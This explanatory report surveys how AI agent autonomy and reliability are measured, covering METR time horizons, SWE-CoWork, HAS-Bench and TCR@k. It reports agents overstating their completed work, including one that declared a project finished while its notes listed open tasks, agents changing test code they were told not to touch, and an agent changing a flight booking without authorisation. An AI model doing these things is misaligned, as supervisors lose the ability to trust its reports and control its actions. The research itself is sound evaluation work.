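How long somebody can leave an agent alone depends on how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Kwa notes that some work isn't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. Taken literally, the curve for the agent with a 60-minute horizon gives a 98% horizon of 60/49 minutes, or about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures because it can't measure them well. Kwa estimates that measuring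 a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The audits of SWE-bench suggest that this would be difficult.

Doubling an agent's time horizon also does not halve the supervision it needs. Kwa expects that even if the agent needed help half as often, its remaining failures would be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

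The horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. METR measured horizons in other fields and found similar ones for mathematics, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models misread the screen. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A company choosing an agent to fill in web forms would learn little from its horizon on software tasks.

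### How firm the numbers are

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the task families, tasks and attempts and fitting the curve again. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

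The choice of tasks causes most of this uncertainty, according to a METR research note of March 2026. The suite had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so a handful could change the result substantially. About 15% of the tasks were public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. When METR asked about contamination, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

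Long tasks are the scarcest and the least well measured. *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. The obstacle is largely money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

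When METR compared these estimates with measured times for the same tasks, 80% were within a factor of four. Estimates at the top of the scale are more likely to be too high, since a task can be there because somebody overestimated its length. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

By contrast, METR lowers its horizon estimates by ignoring failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has provided evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

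The curve itself can give a better model a shorter time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. In METR's note, changing those failures to passes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve there. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

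Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In other work the link may be weaker still. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

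The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, with a shorter doubling time.

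The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks and years are included. With the enlarged suite, METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An error that grows with task length would also distort the rate. Kwa relays a colleague's warning that if METR has misjudged the long tasks in particular, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR's own staff have made many of these criticisms, and METR has acted on several. The January revision fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about 20%. The new suite addresses the shortage of hard tasks, although it relies on estimated times to do so. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates, which it can't measure.

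### Clean tasks with nobody to ask

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that people and agents have the same chance, but most jobs aren't like that. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which is some evidence that the trend isn't just a product of tidy tasks. But even the messier tasks had to be ones a program could score. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automated tests.

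Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between these tests and real work is enormous. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use, he estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, as Faisal reports. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

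Naam inferred those higher numbers from the models' scores on a separate index of AI capabilities; METR didn't measure them. The companies' staff may also have judged a task's length by their own speed, in which case the 5- to 18-fold difference between insiders and contractors would account for much of the gap. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, so there isn't much doubt about the direction of the gap.

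The time horizon is the strongest available measure of an agent's capacity for autonomous work. The agent gets no help, as autonomy requires, and people have done many of the same tasks under similar conditions. The unit stays the same as models improve, so METR can put GPT-4's few minutes and Opus 4.5's five hours on one scale. An ordinary benchmark would have gone from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and stopped being useful. Most of the tasks are private, and METR publishes its error bars and mistakes. The main weakness is that the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, which is too low to count as reliable. METR's 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would want to know, and it is several times shorter.

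The tasks don't test most of what matters in deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. As in SWE-bench, the instructions specify what the agent should produce, and it has nobody to ask. A mistake harms only the test run, so an agent that checks before deleting a file scores no higher than one that deletes it without checking and happens to be right. Two agents with the same time horizon could differ completely in whether they ask questions or check before acting.

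The omissions matter more as the horizon grows. Cotra points out that one person has to do an hour of debugging in one piece, but a team would normally divide up a month-long project, using plans and tickets and working in parallel. She wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for work that takes several weeks. A colleague of hers has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

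Kwa raises the related question of what a three-year time horizon would mean. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback, which would require much more independence. He says "there is no right answer" because, when he wrote the note, METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchanged more than one message.

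## SWE-CoWork: software work in which the agent must ask colleagues

In METR's tasks the agent has nobody to ask, and in τ-bench it has one customer and a detailed policy. But at a company, several people may each know part of what the software should do, and a programmer has to work out whom to ask and when to stop asking and start building. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early attempt to test agents in this situation, placed them in an imaginary software start-up with its own code, documents, project board and chat system, where language models played the colleagues.

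SWE-CoWork, which the company TokenWave AI published in November 2026, applies the idea to large programming assignments. It also tracks each requirement from the first question about it to the agent's final report.

### An assignment with most of the requirements missing

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan et al., 2026) consists of 101 assignments from 101 real software projects in 11 programming languages. For each one, the agent joins a simulated company of 26 colleagues with different responsibilities and knowledge. It starts with a handover note, which averages just over 200 words according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press article on the paper. The agent then has eight hours to find out what to build, build it, test it and write a closing note about what it has finished.

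Suppose the task in the note is to add a way to export invoices from an accounting program. The product manager knows which file format customers need, and a security engineer knows that the export must leave out tax numbers. An old design document describes emailing the file to the customer, but a later chat shows the team dropped this idea. An agent that read only the note and the design document could write working code for the wrong feature.

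Cornelißen reports that an average of six colleagues hold requirements for each assignment in the benchmark. The agent can also search a project board, several versions of each document, chat logs and old code proposals. Some of this material is out of date or contradicts other records, according to the Russian news report *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026). Colleagues may know only part of an answer, send the agent to someone else or put off replying. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which presents another benchmark with simulated colleagues, describes SWE-CoWork's colleagues as answering questions that supply enough context, so an agent that asks the right person a vague question may not get a useful answer.

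SWE-CoWork can include the kind of underspecified task that OpenAI removed from SWE-bench, because an agent can find the missing information if it looks for it.

The assignments are also far larger than SWE-bench's. Cornelißen reports that the average reference solution has nearly 3,000 lines of new production code across 60 files, whereas most fixes in SWE-bench Verified change ten lines or fewer. A low score could therefore result from the amount of code required as well as from the need to ask colleagues. Most people would also struggle to write that much code in eight hours, so a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than people at this work.

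### Passing 63% of the tests and finishing 8% of the assignments

As in SWE-bench, fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour. These are the results that Cornelißen gives for the three best of the 11 models:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. The order of the top two depends on a single assignment, so it is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

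The two columns differ so much because an assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement and, as Antipov explains, breaks nothing that already worked. If the invoice export has the right format and buttons but includes tax numbers, the assignment fails even though most of its tests pass.

Even a fairly good agent rarely meets every requirement of an assignment that has many. If an assignment has ten requirements and the agent has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it will meet eight on average, but its chance of meeting all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. To complete half of such assignments, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several failures, but the calculation shows how an agent can pass many tests and still finish very few assignments.

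Which figure matters more depends on whether someone checks the work, as with reliability on τ-bench. If nobody does, the completion rate is the better guide, and 8% is very low. A reviewer's job would be much easier if the agent accurately reported what it had left undone.

### Asking, following up and reporting

Xuan and colleagues traced Claude Opus 5.5's runs requirement by requirement. An average of 93% of the model's first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for that item, but the model obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

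One reason was that the agent didn't follow up. Cornelißen reports that colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 cases it never went back to them. According to Antipov, it still had several hours left when it dropped these conversations. The agent apparently had trouble keeping track of open questions while it worked on other things, which is a different weakness from not knowing that it needed to ask.

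DeepSeek V4 Pro had the more basic problem of typically not messaging its colleagues at all, and it learned just under 2% of the requirements they held. By this report's definition, an agent that never consults anyone is highly autonomous, but here that meant building software without knowing what the company wanted. The result is also direct evidence that a capable coding model may not ask questions even when its instructions are plainly incomplete and 26 colleagues are available.

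Opus 5.5's reports of what it had finished were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 (31%) failed their tests. Many of these could be honest mistakes, where the agent didn't test its code well enough and believed it worked. An honest mistake is less plausible in one project Antipov describes, where the model declared the work finished while its own notes still listed eight unresolved tasks. Cornelißen reports that it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished in 49 runs.

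Coding agents have made unsupported claims of completion in other tests too. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked them to build 25 agents to specification and gave them a few example cases to practise on. The agents they built often handled the examples but failed on new cases, and the paper lists unfounded reports of completion among the recurring failures. Completion reports matter because a supervisor who isn't watching the work has little other evidence of whether it was done. If nearly a third of the items marked "done" are wrong, someone has to check all of them.

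Agents also overrode decisions that others had already made. Of the 101 assignments, 94 explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, an instruction that needed no clarification from a colleague. In 15 of those 94, according to Cornelißen, agents changed or deleted test code anyway.

The detailed analysis covers only one model, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, classified the agents' behaviour. Cornelißen adds that the researchers describe the links they found between behaviour and results as exploratory. The counts of failed tests are more reliable because a program produced them.

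### Giving the agent all the requirements at once

To measure how much having to ask colleagues held agents back, Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of fail-to-pass tests that each model passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments.

When GPT-6 Astra knew exactly what to build, the share of tests it passed rose from 62.9% to almost 79%. Its failure rate fell from about 37% to 21%, so missing information seems to account for a little over two fifths of its failures. The analysis of Opus 5.5 gives a similar split. Cornelißen reports that, among failed tests the researchers could link to a particular requirement, in 56% the agent knew the requirement but failed to implement it correctly. The two figures come from different models and methods, so their agreement makes both more believable.

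Asking may still matter even though the number of completed assignments stayed the same. To complete an assignment, an agent has to learn every requirement and implement each one correctly, so solving one of these problems isn't enough if the other remains. Nearly all the extra passes must have come in assignments where something else was still failing. Failures in building were enough to prevent completion. If models become much better at building, an agent that collects only 64% of what its colleagues know will still leave most assignments unfinished.

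The completion counts are also too small to show whether complete instructions would raise the true rate by a few percentage points. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 assignments, so the 95% interval for its completion rate is roughly 4% to 15%. The experiment does rule out the possibility that these models would finish most of the work if they had better instructions.

The size of the work probably explains why these results differ from those on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where most agents solved more than 90% of tasks once the instructions covered everything the tests checked. Good instructions are enough for a small repair, but an assignment with thousands of lines of new code gives the agent many more chances to forget or break something.

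### Checking what the agent understood

SWE-CoWork had to run agents twice to separate asking from building. *SWE-Clar* (2026) separates them within each task, using recorded conversations between clients and freelance programmers. GPT-6 Astra reads the client's first request and the conversation that followed, then lists the job's critical requirements, including some that the client only implied. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, whose replies are based on the full list.

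The benchmark then uses questions with reference answers to check whether the agent understood what the client wanted, and acceptance tests to check whether the software does it. In the invoice example, one question might be whether exported files should contain tax numbers. If the client doesn't want them, an agent that answers correctly but exports them anyway has understood the requirement and failed to implement it. A benchmark with only acceptance tests would give full credit to an agent that answered wrongly but happened to leave them out.

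The recorded conversations include the discussion that SWE-bench leaves out. But the client's wishes stay fixed throughout, which makes the test fair but a little unrealistic, since real clients often change their minds when they see a first version.

### Choices with no single right answer

An agent that has asked every sensible question still has to make decisions that nobody mentioned. One of the most common is whether to use a dependency, a package of code that somebody else wrote and maintains. A programmer who needs to read dates from a file can write the code, use a package the project already includes, or add a new one. All three can pass the same tests, but a new package may bring security flaws and will need updates for years.

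*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 such changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. It checked whether each version had a publicly known vulnerability when an agent or a person chose it.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
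| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

The agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while the people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. A safe version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The fixes were also more disruptive, since a major upgrade can force programmers to rewrite code that uses the package.

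The comparison wasn't controlled. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and people were doing the same kinds of task, and people may have been assigned more tasks specifically about security updates. The agents also date from before 2026. Still, the study shows that agents make these decisions constantly, and that a benchmark that only runs tests would not detect the consequences.

The researchers therefore proposed DepDec-Bench, which would score an agent's choice of dependency as well as its test results. Their paper describes a plan and reports no agent scores. Each task would have one version that shows the agent the project's policy on dependencies and another that leaves it out, in which case the grader would apply the benchmark's own rules.

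In one example with a stated policy, the agent must repair code that reads dates, without adding any dependencies. It passes if it uses a suitable package that the project already has, and fails if it adds another or writes its own version. In an example without a stated policy, the agent must repair code that verifies digital signatures on incoming messages. It should use an approved cryptography package, and fails if it invents its own cryptography.

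The hidden policy resembles the unfair tests in SWE-bench, but whether it is unfair depends on the rule. Competent programmers know not to write their own cryptography, and an agent can look up whether a version has a known flaw, but it can't guess that a company has banned a particular supplier. In a real job, it should look for the company's list or ask somebody, but the proposal doesn't include anybody to ask.

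Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already contains a suitable package. The better choice would differ within each pair, so an agent that always or never added packages would fail one of the two tasks. This is a good way to test judgement without assuming that one choice is always best. The researchers accept that some of their tasks may have no definite solution. For those, they suggest describing what agents choose, which would still help a company decide which choices to leave to agents.

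### Simulated colleagues and answers fixed in advance

The low completion rate in SWE-CoWork doesn't hold for all work among colleagues. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published in December, an agent works a nine-hour day in one of 56 simulated companies, each with 15 colleagues. The agent handles routine duties and runs a project with steps that only colleagues can complete. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

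Both benchmarks require everything to be right, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the gap in results. The work and the leading models differ, and the results don't show which difference matters more. The best agent failed on about three days in ten, and a company that left it unsupervised would need to know how serious those failures were.

SWE-CoWork provides evidence about autonomy that SWE-bench and the time horizon can't. It records whether the agent asks, whom it asks, whether it waits for the answer, and whether it stops too early. But its main scores count only passing tests. An agent that questioned six colleagues all day could score the same as one that asked each of them a single good question, although the first would take up far more of their time.

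A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, so the weaknesses of τ-bench's simulated customers are a reason for caution here too. Cornelißen notes that the paper doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. They might well, because someone who has promised to reply later sometimes does so without a reminder, and the agent's failure to follow up would then matter less. Real colleagues can also lose patience, or notice from a question that the agent has misunderstood the whole project.

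*CoworkerBench* compares how benchmarks keep their simulated people reliable. Some build limits into the environment, such as what a simulated person can see or do, while others rely only on instructions in the prompt. Another benchmark, TeachArena, regenerates simulated replies that fail a check. These controls make a test more repeatable, but a simulated colleague who follows the rules perfectly may still behave unlike a real one.

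SWE-CoWork also sets in advance which requirements are correct. If the design document and the chat disagree about emailing invoices, the agent has to find out which one is current, and the private tests contain the answer. In a real company, the product manager and the security engineer might disagree without anyone having settled the matter. The agent would then have to judge whether to make the decision itself or leave it to their manager, and a test with one correct export feature can't show whether it judged well.

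## Methods built to measure autonomy itself

Even SWE-CoWork leaves human involvement out of its main scores. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure autonomy directly. Some rate an agent's autonomy on a scale by reading about the agent or trying it out with a helper. Others inspect its code or count how often it stops for a person.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels according to what the user does. They illustrate every level with the same model, the same request and the same tools, which include browsing the web, running code and writing documents. In that request, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

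- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the research and drives it. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report if the user asks, and it offers code when the user starts to chart some data.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They then divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses datasets. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any point.
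- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can request changes, such as postponing the data analysis, but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires approval.
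- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency stop, but can't do anything else.

Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent might choose a bullet-pointed format and ask the user to approve it. The level names can also confuse readers who compare scales. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the names describe the AI's role, so "consultant" there means an AI that a person asks for advice.

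*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. It did not test how the agents behaved. Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while somebody was designing an agent, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, because a new email or a changed record could trigger them without human involvement.

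A single product can cover most of the scale. One chat assistant might be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at level 3 or above in its "deep research" mode. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. Documents can show which arrangements a product allows and reveal missing safeguards, but they can't show which arrangements customers use. Feng and colleagues consider an emergency stop essential at level 5, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, and all four can run on their own.

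Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The body would then run its own tests, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Feng and colleagues sketch how such a body could test autonomy.

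### Adding help until the agent succeeds

In an assisted evaluation, the agent attempts a set of tasks with a user on standby, who can be a person or another AI system. The evaluator chooses a pass threshold and then follows three steps.

1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it is a level 5 agent.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with a user who does what a level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, add level 3 help, such as advice and preferences, and continue down the scale. The user keeps a record of everything they do.
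3. Once the agent reaches the threshold, use the record to decide which level its user was working at.

Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with consultation. It first passes the threshold with consultation, so it is a level 3 agent.

The agent's level depends heavily on the threshold. At 50%, the same agent would be level 5, because it manages 55% alone. At 70% it would be level 4, and at 90% the evaluator would have to move on to level 2. Feng and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open. An evaluator would presumably set a higher one for work where mistakes are more serious, so the same agent would get a lower level for riskier jobs. That makes sense as advice on how much supervision to provide, but it is an odd way to describe the agent itself.

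A more serious problem is that the procedure finds the help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from the help its developer designed it to seek. For example, a research agent might check its sources with the user whenever the user is available. If it can also complete 80% of the tasks alone, the evaluation will label it level 5, even though its users experience it as level 3. Another agent might never ask for help. If it completes 55% of the tasks alone and 85% when a user volunteers advice, the evaluation will label it level 3, even though in deployment it would consult nobody and fail 45% of the time.

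The second error matters more for certificates, which are supposed to guarantee that an agent won't act more independently than its level allows. The fact that an agent needs advice isn't evidence that it will wait for it. In SWE-CoWork, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 26 colleagues it could ask but typically messaged none of them.

Feng and colleagues say an autonomy evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests, but the first round of their procedure, as written, is close to an ordinary capability test. It resembles the definition in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which treats autonomy as the most complex work an agent can complete unaided above a chosen success rate. A better model could move an agent up several levels even if the agent still asked for help in the same situations. An evaluator could measure requested involvement more directly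 by making the user available from the first run, letting the user help only when asked, and counting the requests.

The procedure can also require many runs, since an agent that turns out to be level 1 has to attempt everything five times. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there. They don't report testing the method, but two experiments with similar designs show some of the difficulties it would face.

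*Magentic-UI* (2025) turned 162 GAIA questions into an interactive test by adding a simulated user whom the agent could ask for help. When a stronger model than the agent's own played the user, the agent answered 42.6% of the questions correctly. It asked for help on only 4.3% of them, about seven questions, although it got more than 90 wrong. When the simulated user had extra information about the tasks, the agent asked for help on 10%. The agent therefore sought far less help than it needed, and an evaluation that offered help unprompted would not have revealed this.

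*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much a human participant can do while keeping the tasks the same. It tests five models on six kinds of work, using five settings that range from full automation to work that the human drives. In one airline task, the customer wants the cheapest economy flights on the following day. Under full automation, the agent doesn't ask about the cabin, keeps the original business-class seats and changes the booking without authorisation. In an equal partnership, it asks about the cabin, confirms the flights and gets permission before making the change. With the human in the lead, it also succeeds, but the exchange takes 50% more turns.

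Across the whole benchmark, agents working in equal partnership with a human completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. Assisted evaluation assumes, by contrast, that an agent will eventually pass if it keeps getting more help. For example, an agent that completed 78% of its tasks with consultation and 74% with closer collaboration might never reach an 80% threshold, in which case the procedure could not assign it a level.

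### Reading the code without running the agent

An evaluator can measure autonomy without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the orchestration code, the part of the harness that determines which agent acts next, what tools it has and when it waits for a person. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents. For example, each AutoGen agent has a `human_input_mode` setting. An agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone.

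Three researchers scored ten applications on five attributes. Cihon and colleagues group two of these attributes, actions and environment, under impact and the other three under oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications scored low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
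| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on their interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

The impact scores describe what an agent could affect, which is closer to agency than to autonomy. The human-in-the-loop row is the most directly relevant to autonomy, and seven of the ten applications got the highest score on it.

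The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which a reader of AutoGen's settings would miss.

Applications made of several agents are also hard to score, because a single score can't represent well a mix of sub-agents that involve a person and sub-agents that don't. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRAG as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that run without one, yet they gave Dream Team the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest.

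The pilot's most useful finding may be that most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings. The people who write a framework therefore influence how much oversight many later products have. One exception was Composio, whose developers consistently overrode the default that keeps AI-written code inside a container.

Code inspection is cheap, and it can't cause an accident because it doesn't involve running the agent. But the code doesn't determine everything the agent will do. The model might ask a useless question or ignore the answer. An AutoGen agent set to "always" can continue by itself after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. Users can also change settings, so a programmer might approve every edit one day and turn on automatic approval the next while running the same code.

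Cihon and colleagues raise a case that is harder to score. One agent needs approval only after it has tried several ways of finding information, while another needs it after every mouse click. Both have a human in the loop, but the first does much more between approvals. Scoring this difference would require a closer look at which actions need approval, and a log of the agent's work would show that better.

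### Counting the interventions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use such logs. They report the task completion rate with at most k human interventions, or TCR@k:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer interventions) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight. Three of the eight needed no intervention, two needed one, two needed two, and one needed five. Then TCR@0, which counts only tasks completed unaided, is 30%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@2 is 70%. With no limit on interventions, the rate is 80%, which is the ordinary benchmark score. Kolluri and colleagues also add up the interventions on completed tasks, which here come to 11.

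In their experiments, an intervention is nearly always an approval. They tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as banking, messaging and booking travel. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. The other three check each action against a security policy and need a person only when the check can't show that the action complies. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5:

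| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | No limit | Interventions on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with policy checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two rows are the most informative about autonomy. The two agents completed the same share of tasks, so they would have tied on an ordinary benchmark. They differed only in the rule for involving a person, and changing that rule raised the share of tasks completed without a person by about eight percentage points.

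Prudentia, the researchers' own design, has the policy in advance and plans around it. It can also ask the user to endorse a source of information once, instead of approving each action based on that source. If an email lists ten jobs, endorsing the email lets the agent do them all with one intervention instead of ten. About nine tenths of the tasks that Prudentia completed needed no intervention, compared with about half for the basic agent.

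The advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, an older model, Prudentia's TCR@0 was 42.5%, below Fides's 50.3%. On a second benchmark, Prudentia needed no approvals, but every user task there was to post a comment or upvote a post.

TCR@k is easy to calculate and keeps the amount of help separate from the final result, but it counts every intervention equally. Endorsing an email that leads to ten actions is a bigger decision than approving one of those actions, and the user gives up the chance to stop the other nine. The count also leaves out planning the work and answering questions about what the user wants, unless the evaluator includes them.

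A high TCR@0 isn't necessarily good. If the developer of the basic agent removed the approval rule, its TCR@0 would rise to 72.3%, because nothing would count as an intervention. TCR@0 is useful for comparing agents that have to meet the same safety standard, as those in the experiment did, but on its own it is little help in judging whether that standard is strict enough.

No person took part in the experiment. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have granted it. Their total includes interventions only from successful tasks, because a real user would probably have rejected some actions on the failed ones. That choice is reasonable, but an agent can have a low total partly because it completes fewer tasks.

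Lassiter and Bent list a simpler measure, the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. A companion measure divides total interventions by the total steps the agent took. This helps when tasks differ in length, because an agent that needs five interventions in a thousand steps is far more independent than one that needs five in ten steps.

### Scoring who sets the tasks

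None of these counts considers where the work came from. An agent that carries out 20 instructions without a question and one that turns a single goal into 20 tasks of its own could have the same TCR@0. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, try to capture the difference for agents that manage supply chains. They calculate two rates:

Initiative rate = tasks the agent created itself / all tasks

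Consultation rate = tasks on which it consulted someone / all tasks

The autonomy score combines them:

Autonomy = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and each organisation chooses its own. Suppose an agent works on 20 tasks, creates 17 of them itself and consults its user on five. Its initiative rate is 0.85 and its consultation rate is 0.25. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.80.

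Another agent that creates only 12 of its 20 tasks but never consults anyone also scores 0.80. A manager might judge these two agents quite differently, so the separate rates are more useful than the total. If the company cares mostly about consultation and weights task creation at 0.2 and consultation at 0.8, the first agent's score falls to 0.77 and the second's rises to 0.92.

The rates also depend on how finely an agent divides its work. If the first agent split the same job into 40 tasks, of which three still came from the user and five still involved a consultation, its score would rise to 0.90 only because there were more tasks.

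Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a business simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each decide how much stock to order. Language models played all four companies for ten simulated weeks. To vary the models' autonomy, the researchers gave one company at a time a prompt based on one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, while the other three kept the level 3 prompt. They ran the game 240 times.

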